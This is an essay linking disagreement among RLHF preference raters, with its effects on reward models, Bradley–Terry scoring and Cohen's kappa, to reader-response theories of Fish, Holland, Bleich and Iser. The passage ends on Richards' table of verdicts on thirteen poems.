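# Shared or Idiosyncratic Readings: What Rater Disagreement Means for Reward Models

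## Preference labels, reward models and theories of reading

A preference label is one person's recorded choice of the better of two responses that a language model has written to the same prompt. AI companies collect these labels in bulk and use them to train their chat assistants, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The raters who supply the labels often disagree. *Position* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) cites a count of two public datasets in which more than 30% of the examples contain disagreement. Literary theorists met a similar problem earlier with poems and novels. Readers interpret the same text differently, and theorists have disputed since the 1960s whether the difference lies in the text, in the individual reader, or in reading habits that groups of people share.

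### From one choice to a trained model

A language model is first trained to predict text. At this stage it is called a base model, and it continues whatever text it receives. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a handbook on the later stages of training, gives the example of a question about the capital of Italy. A base model may well follow it with another quiz question, because quiz questions tend to appear one after another in its training data. Post-training is everything developers do afterwards to turn the base model into an assistant. They usually start by training the model to imitate example answers, then use preference labels.

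In *Lecture 8* of an online course on RLHF, Lambert presents side by side two poems that two chatbots wrote in February 2025 when asked for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. Poem A is in neat rhyming couplets and describes a fish who finds endless wonders in a small bowl. Poem B rhymes only occasionally and plays on the saying that goldfish have a three-second memory, so every lap of the bowl feels new.

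Suppose a developer shows a rater both poems and the rater marks a preference on a scale. (In practice, both poems would more likely come from the developer's own current model, since labels on a model's own output train it better.) *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook for the course, describes a five-point scale that runs from A much better to B much better, with a tie in the middle. Anthropic's early scale had eight points and no midpoint, so raters had to favor one response. Developers then generally discard the strength of the preference and keep only the choice, in this case A. The label doesn't show whether A is a good poem, since both might be poor.

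Developers ask people to choose between answers because choosing is easy and nobody has written a formula for a good answer that a computer could maximize. People can tell which of two poems is better even if they couldn't write either.

The developer next trains a reward model, usually a language model modified to output a single number for a prompt and a response. Training adjusts it until the chosen responses tend to get higher numbers than the rejected ones. The raters are not involved after that. The assistant in training writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring responses more likely. According to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), developers use a reward model because human judgment is expensive and the model makes a limited supply of it go further. A rater's click on a goldfish poem can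 therefore affect answers to prompts that the rater never saw. Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs less computation because it skips the separate reward model and trains the assistant on the pairs themselves. It uses the same labels and relies on the same assumption about what they mean.

### The Bradley–Terry model

That assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, which bears the names of the two statisticians who published it in 1952. It gives each response a score, r, and makes the chance of a choice depend only on the difference between two scores:

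P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

When the scores are equal, the chance that a rater chooses A is one half. As A's lead grows, the chance approaches 1 without reaching it. Say that 60 of 100 raters choose poem A and 40 choose poem B. Setting the left side to 0.6 and solving gives exp(r_A − r_B) = 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so the gap between the scores is ln(1.5), about 0.41. Only the gap has meaning, because adding the same constant to every score changes no predicted choice, as Oakland University's *Reward Model Training Demo* explains for beginners.

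To fit the scores, the training program calculates how probable the rater's choice on each pair is under the current scores. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, so a confident wrong prediction incurs a much larger penalty than an uncertain one. Xu and colleagues note that the major public datasets hold either one rater's label or one consensus label for each pair. The training data therefore rarely show a 60–40 split directly, and the reward model has to infer it from choices scattered across similar pairs.

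The formula has no term for the rater, so everyone's labels go into one set of scores, as if a single, somewhat unreliable person had made all the choices. *Deep Learning for Physicists* gives the usual interpretation, that a high reward is a sign that most people think the response is good. This is fair if the raters share a view that the scores can approach, but a single score can fail badly if they don't.

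### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of pairs on which two raters make the same choice. It can mislead, because two raters who choose by tossing coins will agree half the time. For two raters drawn at random from the pool that split 60–40 over the goldfish poems, the chance of agreement is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%, barely above chance.

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for luck. With p_o for the observed agreement rate and p_e for the rate to expect by chance,

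kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance. Chance agreement is how often the raters would agree if each kept their overall habits but applied them without regard to the pair being judged. If two raters agree on 70 pairs out of 100 and each chooses the left-hand response half the time, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is (0.70 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 0.4. If each instead chooses the left-hand response 80% of the time, chance agreement rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%, and the same 70% agreement gives a kappa of only about 0.06. Variants of kappa handle more than two raters.

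Kappa measures how much raters agree beyond chance, but it doesn't show why they disagree. It can be near zero for two careful raters with unrelated tastes or for two bored raters clicking at random.

### What human labels are for in 2026

Post-training no longer relies only on human choices. For mathematics and code, developers now use verifiable rewards, where a program rather than a rater checks whether the answer matches or the tests pass. AI feedback has also replaced some human comparisons, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI, where a language model compares responses using written principles. People remain most useful where no right answer exists. Lambert's examples are judging which poem is better, which explanation is clearer and which tone is kinder.

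The largest developers still collect such judgments but disclose little about them. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 briefly describes paid workers who help improve the company's models through "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Anthropic does not give the number of labels or their weight in training, and it describes the aim of post-training as behavior in line with the values in Claude's constitution, which the company wrote. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), a disclosure for the European Union, lists human-preference data among the post-training data of the Gemini 3 Pro family.

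OpenAI is harder to classify. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers synthetic data, user interactions and material created by vendors and experienced professionals, but doesn't mention preference labels. The omission proves little, since the form has no question about them. In its undated submission, *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI does state that it aligns its models to human preferences during post-training.

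*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, describes human feedback as still central to post-training, even though developers now often add synthetic data generated from constitutions and model specifications. That is probably right, but outsiders can't measure how much developers rely on human feedback. According to Lambert, the balance between human and AI labels in the latest models is unknown, and as of 2026 no developer has released an open model with its full human preference data and collection methods.

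Smaller teams often get human judgments indirectly or not at all. A modest labeling contract costs around $500,000, and many newcomers use AI feedback or someone else's reward model instead. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published training recipe, took its rewards from an open reward model. It used the prompts from HH-RLHF, an older Anthropic collection of human-labeled dialogues, but not the labels. Labels can also enter after a model's release. Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* describes how customers can adjust Gemini with their own preference pairs.

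Human labels are also used to evaluate reward models. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) sorts reward model benchmarks by the source of their correct answers. Some use verifiable correctness. HelpSteer3, a dataset from the chipmaker NVIDIA, uses a majority vote among people, and a few benchmarks use one person's choice. A majority-vote benchmark counts a reward model as wrong when it agrees with the minority. Collecting human comparisons has also become a business. Lambert reports that Arena, a website where visitors choose between two chatbots' answers, reached about $100 million in annualized revenue within about eight months of launching a paid testing service.

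So the labels still matter, and the raters who produce them are mostly unseen. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) puts the question of whose feedback is used first among the problems with RLHF.

### Three kinds of reader-response theorist

Literary critics were arguing over whose response counts long before reward models existed. Reader-response criticism, which developed in the United States and Germany in the 1960s and 1970s, held that a text's meaning comes about through reading, so critics have to study readers as well as texts. Its opponents were the New Critics, who located meaning in the text alone and ruled out any appeal to the author's intention or the reader's psychology. An early forerunner of reader-response criticism was I. A. Richards, who in 1929 analyzed Cambridge undergraduates' responses to poems and treated much of what he found as misreading, which assumes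 that there is a right reading.

One common scheme divides theorists of reading into individualists, uniformists and experimenters. Individualists, among them Norman Holland and David Bleich, hold that the reader's personality shapes the response. Uniformists hold that the text leads readers to much the same response, with variations that a critic can ignore. The usual example is Wolfgang Iser, who thought that readers fill gaps within limits the text sets. Experimenters run psychological studies on a defined set of readers. The scheme is a little untidy, since "experimenter" names a method and the other two labels name beliefs about where responses come from. Stanley Fish fits it badly because he traced agreement among readers to interpretive communities, groups of people who share learned ways of reading. A company that pays thousands of people to compare pairs of texts is in effect running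 an experimenter's study, though it seldom looks at the results that way.

### Why a rater has to interpret

To choose between the goldfish poems, a rater must first decide what the prompt asks for, including whether a "short poem" has to rhyme and whether the fish must declare its optimism or can simply look forward to fresh flakes. One reader takes the three-second memory as a joke, while another takes it as a false statement about goldfish and marks poem B down for it. The prompt doesn't specify which reading is right. Written instructions narrow the choice, and OpenAI gave the raters for InstructGPT, an early RLHF model, pages of guidance on what counts as helpful, truthful and harmless. But raters also have to interpret the guidance and decide what "helpful" could mean for a poem about a goldfish.

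Simpler requests raise the same difficulty. In another of Lambert's examples, the rater compares the bare answer "Paris" with one that adds a date and the Eiffel Tower. A rater who reads the question as a request for one fact has reason to choose the short answer, and one who reads it as curiosity about the city, the long one. Xu and colleagues list factual accuracy, conciseness, empathy and tone among the qualities that raters weigh differently. They treat these differences as legitimate and distinguish them from errors, such as a misclick or a misunderstood instruction. The distinction is sound, but a bare label can't show it, because a misclick and a considered judgment both enter the dataset as "A". HelpSteer3 preserves more information than most datasets, because its professional annotators wrote a rationale for each pair, as *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) describes.

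When raters disagree, the same preference labels can express different kinds of reading. The Bradley–Terry model returns a gap of 0.41 for the 60–40 split whichever of four explanations is true. All hundred raters may have shared a reading of the prompt and wanted the same things from a poem, with the two poems so close by that standard that small slips decided the vote. The readings may differ by group, with sixty raters expecting verse to rhyme and forty not caring. Each rater may instead have a personal reading, unexplained by any group, that would lead to the same choice next week. Or many raters may have had no stable reading and would choose differently tomorrow.

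## Fish's account of interpretive communities

Suppose the hundred raters split over the goldfish poems because sixty of them had learned to expect rhyme and forty hadn't. Stanley Fish, an American critic and Milton scholar, explained disagreements about poems in much this way. In *Interpreting the "Variorum"*, Fish (1976) argued that readers agree when they have learned the same ways of reading, and that nothing in the text decides the matter for them. It is much harder to believe that the text contributes nothing than that people with different training read differently, and a developer who finds Fish useful on training doesn't have to accept both claims.

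### From a disputed word to a theory of reading

Fish's title refers to a scholarly commentary that gathers more than two centuries of criticism of Milton's poems. Many of the critics' disputes remain unresolved. In one sonnet, Milton invites a friend to dinner, wine and music, and ends by saying that whoever can judge such delights, "and spare / To interpose them oft, is not unwise." He is recommending the delights if "spare" means "leave time for", but warning against them if it means "refrain from". A. S. P. Woodhouse, one of the commentary's editors, thought "refrain from" was plainly correct. His co-editor Douglas Bush reviewed much of the same evidence and concluded the opposite.

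Editors had tried to resolve the disagreement over the word, but Fish treated it as information about reading. Instead of choosing a side, he asked what it meant that readers had always disagreed. He answered that they reach the end of the sonnet expecting Milton's verdict on such pleasures and find that they have to supply it themselves.

That answer still assumes that readers in general have the experience Fish describes, an assumption he abandons in the second half of the essay. In *Lycidas*, Milton's elegy for a drowned friend, one line is "He must not float upon his wat'ry bier" and the next begins "Unwept". According to Fish, a reader pauses after "bier", takes the line almost as a promise of rescue, and then discovers at "Unwept" that there will only be mourning. This experience depends on pausing at the line ending, which matters only to people who have learned to read verse in lines.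 Fish concluded that this habit of attention creates the line ending as a feature of the poem. He extended the point to alliteration, which he traced to conventions of spelling and hearing, and to the facts of grammar, which change with the linguist's theory.

An interpretive strategy, in Fish's sense, is a learned way of reading that a reader has before meeting the text and that determines what the reader notices in it. Fish uses his own reading of *Lycidas* as an example. He has decided before he opens it that it is a pastoral and that Milton wrote it, so he looks for meaning in the flowers and shepherds and identifies a lament and a consolation. If he had decided that it was a record of fantasies and defenses, as Norman Holland's psychoanalytic criticism might suggest, he would have found a different poem.

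A determined reader can also apply one strategy to every text. Augustine told Christians that everything in Scripture points to the love of God and neighbor. If a passage seemed not to, they should read it figuratively and keep interpreting it until it did, so no passage can count against the rule. Fish thought any set of interpretive strategies could succeed in the same way, though few have succeeded as spectacularly.

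Fish uses the idea of an interpretive community, which consists of everyone who shares a set of interpretive strategies, to answer two difficulties he himself raises. Different readers often respond alike to the same text, and one reader responds differently to different texts. Both facts suggest that texts have properties of their own that readers pick up. In his account, readers in one community agree because they apply the same strategies, so their agreement is evidence of what they have learned and not of a property of the poem. A single reader's responses vary because one person belongs to several communities. Wilson's 2010 encyclopedia entry on the term gives the example of Paul of Tarsus, who read the Hebrew scriptures as prophecies of Jesus only after his conversion. Communities also grow and decline, people move between them, and readers forget strategies or drop them when they go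 out of fashion.

A rater, like any other reader, can belong to several interpretive communities. A schoolteacher who also reads a lot of modern poetry might choose poem A when the prompt looks like a request for a classroom poem and poem B when it looks like a request for a good one. These choices would look inconsistent in a dataset, but both would follow a learned rule, and other teachers with the same reading habits might switch on the same prompts.

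### The list on the blackboard

Fish's best-known evidence comes from two morning courses he taught in the same room at the State University of New York at Buffalo in the summer of 1971. The 9:30 class studied linguistics and literary criticism. The 11:00 class studied seventeenth-century English religious poetry, and had been learning to spot Christian symbols and to read figures in the Old Testament as anticipating Christ. In *How to Recognize a Poem When You See One*, a 1979 lecture, Fish recalls leaving the early class's assignment on the blackboard. It was a column of the surnames of five linguists and a literary critic: Jacobs-Rosenbaum, Levin, Thorne, Hayes and Ohman. He had put a question mark in brackets after the last name because he couldn't remember whether it ended in one *n* or two. Before the second class arrived, he drew a frame around the list and wrote "p. 43" above it.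 He then told the students that it was a religious poem of the kind they had been studying and asked them to interpret it.

The students began interpreting the poem at once. The first to speak thought it was probably a hieroglyph in the shape of a cross or an altar. Jacobs became Jacob's ladder, the Christian's ascent to heaven, though here the climber went up a rose tree (*Rosenbaum* in German), which stood for the Virgin Mary. Thorne was the crown of thorns. Levin suggested both the priestly tribe of Levi and the unleavened bread of the Exodus, and Ohman could be "omen", "Oh Man" or "amen". The students had real trouble only with Hayes. They also counted three Hebrew names, two Christian ones and one that was ambiguous, and decided that the question mark signaled the ambiguity. One student counted letters and found that the most prominent were S, O and N.

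Fish's students knew beforehand that they were looking at a poem, so they looked for what they had learned poems contain, and found it. This reverses the usual view, in which people recognize a poem by its features, such as dense language or patterned sound. Fish compares a definition of poetry to a recipe, because readers use it as instructions for reading anything labeled a poem.

Fish insists that this doesn't make reading a private matter. The students could work in unison because they had learned the recipe from the same sort of teachers, and he even says that no way of seeing is ever individual or idiosyncratic. A second classroom story supports the milder claim, that people with similar training read alike. When a student, William Newlin, waved his hand during a lecture, Fish asked the others what he was doing, and they all gave what seemed to them the obvious answer, that he wanted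 permission to speak. Someone who had never been a student might have thought he was pointing at the lights, and young schoolchildren might have assumed he needed the bathroom.

### Blake's tiger and the minority label

Interpretive communities should explain disagreement as well as agreement. In *What Makes an Interpretation Acceptable?*, Fish discusses a dispute over William Blake's poem "The Tyger", in which the speaker asks the tiger whether its maker also made the Lamb. In 1954 Kathleen Raine argued that the tiger is evil and that the answer is beyond doubt no. She cited, among other evidence, the word "forests" in the second line, which she said Blake always used for the fallen natural world. Ten years later E. D. Hirsch was just as certain that Blake was celebrating the tiger's holiness. He also cited "forests", which suggested to him tall, straight, orderly forms. Fish argues that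 each critic's interpretation came first, and the word then obviously supported it. An appeal to the text can't settle such a dispute, because the critics disagree about what the text contains.

Fish adds that people who believe in determinate meaning, a single meaning fixed in the text, can explain disagreement only as a kind of theological error. They must hold that the truth is in plain view and that some readers perversely fail to see it. He suggests that the only available model for this failure is original sin.

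Something similar happens to minority labels. Datasets and benchmarks that keep only the majority's choice treat the other labels as mistakes. The Bradley–Terry model can give poem B a 40% chance of being chosen without implying that anyone made a mistake. But it can't represent forty particular people who would choose B every time and could explain why. In both cases, the developer learns nothing from the disagreement about how anyone reads.

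Fish overstates his case. A believer in determinate meaning can also attribute disagreement to missing evidence or unclear wording, and the editors of the Milton commentary printed their differences without treating them as moral failings. Some minority labels are also mistakes. A misclick doesn't reflect a reading, and nothing in Fish's theory justifies preserving it. In *Stanley Fish*, a 2016 interview with Parker, he said that judgments of right and wrong are fully available inside a community, and in most cases obligatory. He rejects the idea of an impartial standard that could judge between communities. A rater who prefers "Milan" to "Rome" as the capital of Italy has made an error by the standards of everyone doing the job. Fish's comparison is relevant only where competent people apply different standards, as they might when judging a poem.

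Fish also accepts that critics may rule some readings out. The critic Wayne Booth reported that every reader of *Pride and Prejudice* he had met saw jokes against the pompous clergyman Mr. Collins in the passage where Collins lists his reasons for marrying. Booth took this as a sign that the text limits how it can be read. Fish replied that a reader who saw no jokes there would be one who found Collins's reasons sound, and that nobody who had sat in Booth's classes was likely to hold those values or be allowed to. Agreement within a group of readers may therefore reflect how that group was formed. Likewise, if a hundred raters whom one company recruited and trained all agree on a pair, the pair may be easy, or the company may have hired nobody who would see it differently.

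### Objections and Fish's replies

The most obvious weakness of the blackboard episode is that Fish told the students they were looking at a poem. They had also spent weeks on religious verse, and they spoke aloud, so each could build on earlier answers. *Stanley Fish and the Constructivist Basis of Postclassical Narratology* (Jahn, 1999), a largely sympathetic account, calls the episode an informal experiment. The episode had no comparison group to separate the effect of shared training from obedience or conformity. The reviewer of Fish's book in The New York Review of Books (1981) wondered whether the students were pretending for the benefit of a gullible professor.

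Fish replies that he repeated the exercise at nine or ten universities in three countries, always with the same result, even when the participants knew from the start that the list was an assignment. This answers the charge of deception but somewhat strengthens the suspicion that people were playing along, since participants who knew what the list was and still produced a religious reading showed only that they could do the exercise. He also replies that seeing the list as an assignment takes just as much interpretation. A person has to know what a class is, and that students do some of its work outside it, to see a column of names as homework. This is true, but the two readings still aren't equal. The students thought that the question mark signaled an ambiguity between Hebrew and Christian. Fish put it there because he couldn't remember a spelling, and the anecdote is funny only because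 he and his audience know that.

The names also seem to have made a difference. Fish maintains that any list would have worked, and offers one from the Kenyon College faculty (Temple, Jordan, Seymour, Daniels, Star, Church). Those names are suspiciously easy to read religiously. He claims that even a blank sheet would do, since a religious reader could see it as the void before creation. But students using the same strategy immediately saw a crown of thorns in "Thorne" and almost nothing in "Hayes." Fish admits that this difference is "not without consequence" and sets it aside. If the strategy alone determined the reading, it is hard to see why one name should be more difficult than another.

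The reviewer in The New York Review of Books points out that a strategy can determine what kind of evidence counts, such as whether a critic may use an author's biography, but not what the evidence then shows. The student who counted letters illustrates this. Religious poetry of the period gave the student a reason to count, but in the names as they were written on the board, A, E, N and O occur four times each and S only three times, the same as H. If "prominent" meant frequent, the student was wrong, and a believer in the poem could have found that out by counting again.

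A deeper problem is that the theory may be impossible to refute. If two raters agree about the goldfish poems, Fish would put them in the same community. If they disagree about a limerick the next day, he could say that they belong to different communities, that one of them has moved, or that each is drawing on another of several memberships. No pattern of labels could count against the theory, because it identifies communities by the agreement it is supposed to explain. Fish more or less concedes this. He closes the 1976 essay by telling his readers that they will agree with him only if they already do. In *Interpreting "Interpreting the Variorum"* (1976), his answer to critics, he calls his method of describing readers' experience a "superior fiction" whose starting point nobody can prove right, and says that it frees him from the obligation to be right and requires only that he be interesting.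 That standard may be enough for a critic, but someone who has to predict the next label would need to identify the communities by some other means, such as the raters' training, before looking at their labels.

Dissent and change are also hard for Fish to explain. If a community's strategies determine what its members notice, it isn't clear how a member could notice that the strategies are bad. Morss (2003), in *Who's Afraid Of The Big Bad Fish?*, reports that Andrew Goldsmith, a critic of Fish's views on law, compares Fish's community to Alcatraz and objects that the theory is a cultural determinism with no room for individual will or criticism.

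Fish can point to a good deal of disagreement and change within interpretive communities. Communities contain subcommunities, and an article that excites the editors of one journal will distress those of another. Old strategies also shape the new ones that oppose them. In a famous essay, Wimsatt and Beardsley had argued that critics must not confuse what a poem is with what it does to a reader, and for years a reviewer could dismiss a book just by showing that it committed this "affective fallacy". This gave Fish a position to oppose, and he argued that a poem *is* what it does. By 1980 the study of readers had its own newsletter and conference sessions. In later work, according to Morss, Fish described the community as a "moving project" and acknowledged that he needed to explain more about conflict and change within it.

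These replies explain fairly well what form a rebellion takes, but not why one member rebels and a colleague with the same education doesn't. Fish could divide the community again, or say that the rebel has an unusual mix of memberships. But if he keeps dividing until each subcommunity has one member, "community" just means personal taste. A rater whose choices fit no group would be a problem for Fish's claim that no reading is idiosyncratic, and he could avoid the problem only by making the claim true by definition.

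Steven Mailloux raised one of the earliest objections, and it matters more for preference labels than it did for Milton. He argued in Critical Inquiry (1976) that Fish confuses reading, the moment-by-moment process of taking in a text, with criticism, the account a critic gives of it. Critics may disagree because they belong to different communities of critics, even if they read in much the same way. A preference label resembles criticism because the rater gives it after reading. Two raters could both enjoy the joke about the three-second memory, yet one could mark poem B down because they believe a short poem should rhyme. Their labels would differ even though they had read the same way until they judged. A community of raters, if there is one, may therefore share rules for judging answers rather than a way of seeing them.

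### What the account can mean for raters

Demographic groups are the easiest for a company to record, but they may not be interpretive communities in Fish's sense, which limits how his account can be applied to preference data. Fish told Parker that people often misunderstand the term. It refers to people whose education and initiation into a practice have shaped how they see things, not to people with a common interest, such as *Star Wars* fans. By that definition, two retired proofreaders on different continents could belong to the same community, while twin sisters might not. Wilson notes that members needn't have met or know that the community exists. So a study that finds little difference between men and women, or between young and old, isn't evidence against Fish's account. A difference would support it only if people in the two groups had learned to read differently.

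The other limit comes from Fish's skepticism about evidence. He argues that nobody can know whether another reader belongs to the same community, because any evidence for it would itself need interpreting. The only proof is a nod of recognition from a fellow member who says "we know", and neither of them could prove it to a third party. A researcher with a spreadsheet of labels is such a third party, so by Fish's standard no statistical method could establish that two raters share a community. Developers don't have to adopt that standard, since a reward model only needs to predict choices, but if they reject it, they can't claim Fish's authority for the groups they find.

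Several patterns would still fit his account. Raters with the same training should agree more with each other than with outsiders, even on pairs none of them has seen. People who disagree about the goldfish poems should divide the same way over other pairs of rhymed and unrhymed poems. Changing the description of the task, for example from judging a poetry competition to choosing a verse for a birthday card, should shift the choices of people with similar training in the same direction. When raters write down their reasons, opposing sides should sometimes cite the same words, as Raine and Hirsch did with "forests". People who learn a new way of judging should start to choose like those who already use it.

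Finding all of this would show that learned and shared habits affect preference labels, but not that readers create the texts they judge. The same patterns would appear if both poems had definite features and training only taught people which ones to care about. Preference data also depend on something staying fixed, because researchers can count a disagreement only when two raters have judged the same pair. The reviewer in The New York Review of Books made a similar objection to Fish, arguing that two interpretations of a Keats sonnet must have some object in common, or there would be no reason to group them together. Fish would answer that shared conventions produce this sameness too, down to the letters on the page. He may be right, but every rater in the pool shares those conventions, so they can't explain why sixty chose one poem and forty the other.

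## Theories that put the individual reader or the text in charge

Individualists would look to the raters' personalities to explain the 60–40 split, while uniformists would treat it as a minor variation in a response that the text largely controls. Norman Holland started close to the uniformist view, then moved to a version of the individualist one after recording what readers said.

### Holland's five readers

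In *The Dynamics of Literary Response* (1968), Holland wrote as if a story worked like a mind, with an unconscious fantasy at its center and defenses that made the fantasy bearable. In his account, readers absorbed this whole process from the text and adjusted it slightly to suit themselves. Mailloux points out in *Interpretive Conventions* (1982) that this easily explains why readers agree, since they all absorb the same process. But the responses Holland collected from real readers differed far too much for slight adjustments to explain.

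He therefore moved the fantasies and defenses out of the text and into the reader. For *5 Readers Reading* (1975), he studied five students of English literature, whom he called Sam, Saul, Shep, Sebastian and Sandra. One of their texts was William Faulkner's "A Rose for Emily", about a Southern woman who poisons her suitor and keeps his body in her bed for decades. The narrator recalls how the townspeople used to picture the young Emily, as a slender figure in white behind her father, who has his back to her and holds a horsewhip, with the open front door framing them both. Holland thought the description as exact as a photograph, but he found that the five students gave dramatically different versions of it.

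Holland attributed the differences to each reader's "identity theme", a core of personality that stays the same through everything a person does. *Norman N. Holland's Thinking*, a short outline of his ideas, defines identity as this theme plus the history of the variations a person has acted out on it. He compared the person to a musician who can play endless variations on one melody. In his view, reading is one more variation, in which people use the text to re-create themselves.

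Holland divided the process into four parts: defenses, expectations, fantasies and transformations. Suppose one reader of the doorway scene has spent a lifetime winning over frightening people, and another has spent a lifetime avoiding them. Both expect trouble from a man with a horsewhip. The first might notice that he is facing away from Emily and decide that he is guarding her, which defends the reader against the threat and satisfies a fantasy of having a powerful protector. The second might concentrate on the distant figure in white, who is safe as long as nobody turns around. Each then transforms the scene into a reading of the whole story, which the first sees as a tale of lost protection and the second as a tale of hiding.

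Holland's theory explains disagreement well, but it makes agreement harder to explain. If readers re-create themselves as they read, it isn't obvious why many of them should find the same thing in a story. Holland could say that they have similar identity themes, but Mailloux shows that he also relied on the text. Holland wrote of "raw materials" that different readers take from the same poem, and of readers who do more or less violence to its plain sense. This is inconsistent with his theory, because readers can't do violence to a plain sense unless it exists before they create it, though the concession makes the theory more believable.

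Holland's evidence for the identity themes is weaker than his evidence that readers differ. He had only five readers and interpreted them himself, and a theme broad enough to cover everything a person does can be made to fit almost any remark that person makes. He held that we can know another person's identity only through our own, so by his own theory the five portraits are partly portraits of him. He also granted that his argument looked circular, but replied that this circularity was simply the human condition. He could at least have reduced it by having one person write the personality sketches without seeing the responses and another try to match the two. Without such a test, the book shows that five students with similar training can differ widely over one clear sentence, but not that personality made them differ. The cause might have been their upbringing, their other courses or their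 mood that afternoon.

### Bleich's negotiating class

David Bleich, the other leading individualist, thought that Holland conceded too much to the text. Holland held that nobody could separate the subjective and objective parts of a reading, but Bleich separated them strictly and treated meaning as entirely subjective. In *Subjective Criticism* (1978), he argued that a poem doesn't exist as a meaningful object until someone responds to it. In his account, the reader then feels a need to explain the response, and people usually call this explanation an interpretation.

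Bleich still wanted his students to produce knowledge together, so he added a third stage, negotiation. Each student wrote a "response statement" describing what they had perceived in the text, what they had felt, and which memories it had brought back. The class then discussed the statements and tried to reach a shared view. With goldfish poem B, one student might report laughing at the three-second memory, while another might be reminded of visiting a grandfather with dementia. The class might come to agree that the joke works only for readers who don't think of the fish as a person, and Bleich would count that agreement as new knowledge.

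Mailloux doubts that class discussion is possible under Bleich's theory. If readers create every text they read, they must also create their classmates' response statements, and a class of twenty would be discussing twenty versions of each statement. Bleich proposed that people share motives, such as a wish to agree, which explains why they would negotiate but not how they could succeed. He also cited Fish and Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, as allies. But both thought members of a community share a way of seeing before they look at anything, whereas Bleich's students come to share one only by talking. Mailloux was not neutral, since he wanted a social theory of reading and by 1982 found Fish's answer to his own earlier objection convincing. His criticism of Bleich is still sound, because the class makes more sense if the students already share a language and a poem and differ in what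 the poem means to them.

Bleich's distinction between the first response and the negotiated one remains useful for preference labels. Raters who agree after discussing a pair may have read it differently at first. A dataset with one consensus label per pair doesn't show whether the raters agreed from the start or only after discussion.

### Iser's fixed stars

Wolfgang Iser, a German theorist, gave the text more control over interpretation. He compared readers to two people looking at the night sky, where one sees a plough and the other a dipper. The stars in a literary text are fixed, he wrote, but the lines that join them can vary. He expected readers to mostly agree about the plot and to differ more about its significance, where they have to choose among possibilities.

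A text also creates a role for its reader, which Iser called the "implied reader". His main example comes from Henry Fielding's novel *Tom Jones*. Fielding introduces Squire Allworthy as a perfect man and soon afterwards has the hypocrite Captain Blifil fool him with a show of piety. Fielding doesn't tell readers that Allworthy is a poor judge of character, so they have to conclude it themselves to reconcile the perfect man with the dupe. Iser called this missing connection a "blank". Toker (1994), in *If Everything Else Fails, Read the Instructions*, explains that Iser saw fiction as a necessarily incomplete set of instructions for imagining something. Readers fill in the rest, but the instructions limit what they can reasonably add.

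Fish attacked this account in "Why No One's Afraid of Wolfgang Iser" (*Diacritics*, March 1981). He thought Iser had avoided controversy by agreeing with everybody, since the theory gave the text authority and the reader freedom. This requires separating what the text gives from what the reader supplies, and Fish denied that anyone could do so. A reader who believes that a perfectly good man is bound to be easy to deceive, for example, sees no conflict between Allworthy's perfection and his being duped. The blank exists only for readers with a different idea of perfection. Fish concluded that the stars, which Iser had treated as fixed in the text, vary as much as the lines readers draw between them.

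Fish made the same argument about "Arcadian Simplicity", a chapter title in Thackeray's *Vanity Fair* that Iser had called explicitly ironic. Fish argued that the title is ironic only to someone who has already decided what Thackeray intended. Iser answered, in a passage Fish quotes, that the chapter and its heading are there in any case. Fish replied, as he had about the list on the blackboard, that even seeing the words as a chapter heading takes interpretation.

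Toker defends Iser by pointing out that he had already considered the belief that perfect people can't recognize a fraud, and had treated it as one stage in a reader's thinking. Later in the novel, Allworthy's decisions, both in private matters and as a magistrate, have dire results, and a reader who admired his innocence will probably have to think again. This fairly corrects Fish's use of the example, but it doesn't refute him. Fish could invent another reader, one who thinks that good men often do harm and that this is no fault in them. Toker leaves open whether the admirer of innocence would be persuaded.

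On the wider question, Fish proves less than he claims. He shows that readers need some prior knowledge to recognize a chapter heading or to find Allworthy's mistake surprising. But far more people have the knowledge needed for the first than for the second, and a feature that every literate reader notices is fixed for practical purposes. All hundred raters can see that poem A rhymes throughout, even if they disagree about whether it should. Both sides also rely on imaginary readers, which weakens their arguments. Iser describes what a text leads "the reader" to do, and Fish answers with a reader he has invented. Mailloux complains that Iser gives few examples of conflicting readings. Experiments are needed to find out whether real readers notice the same features in a text.

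### Thirteen poems without names

I. A. Richards ran the most famous of these experiments in the 1920s and described it in *Practical Criticism* (Richards, 1929). He gave audiences at Cambridge and elsewhere printed sheets of four poems at a time, without the poets' names, and told them little more than that the poems were perhaps a mixed lot. Most of the audience were undergraduates studying English, with roughly equal numbers of men and women. They had a week to write whatever they liked about each poem, anonymously, and about 60% handed something in. Few of these respondents read any poem fewer than four times, and some recorded ten or twelve readings. A rater is likely to give a chatbot's answer much less attention.

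An appendix gives the verdicts on all thirteen poems, as percentages. In order of popularity, they were:

| Author of the poem | Favorable | Unfavorable | Non-committal |
|---|---|---|---|
| J. D. C. Pellew | 54 | 31 | 15 |
| G. A. Studdert Kennedy | 53 | 42 | 5 |
| Edna St. Vincent Millay | 52 | 35 | 13 |
| Christina Rossetti | 51 | 43 | 6 |
| Alfred Noyes | 48 | 41 | 11 |
| Philip James Bailey | 45 | 37 | 18 |
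| Wilfred Rowland Childe | 44 | 33 | 23 |
| G. H. Luce | 37 | 36 | 27 |
| Gerard Manley Hopkins | 31 | 59 | 10 |
| Thomas Hardy | 31 | 42 | 27 |
| John Donne | 30 | 42 | 28 |
| D. H. Lawrence | 19 | 66 | 15 |
| Henry Wadsworth Longfellow | 5 | 92 | 3 |

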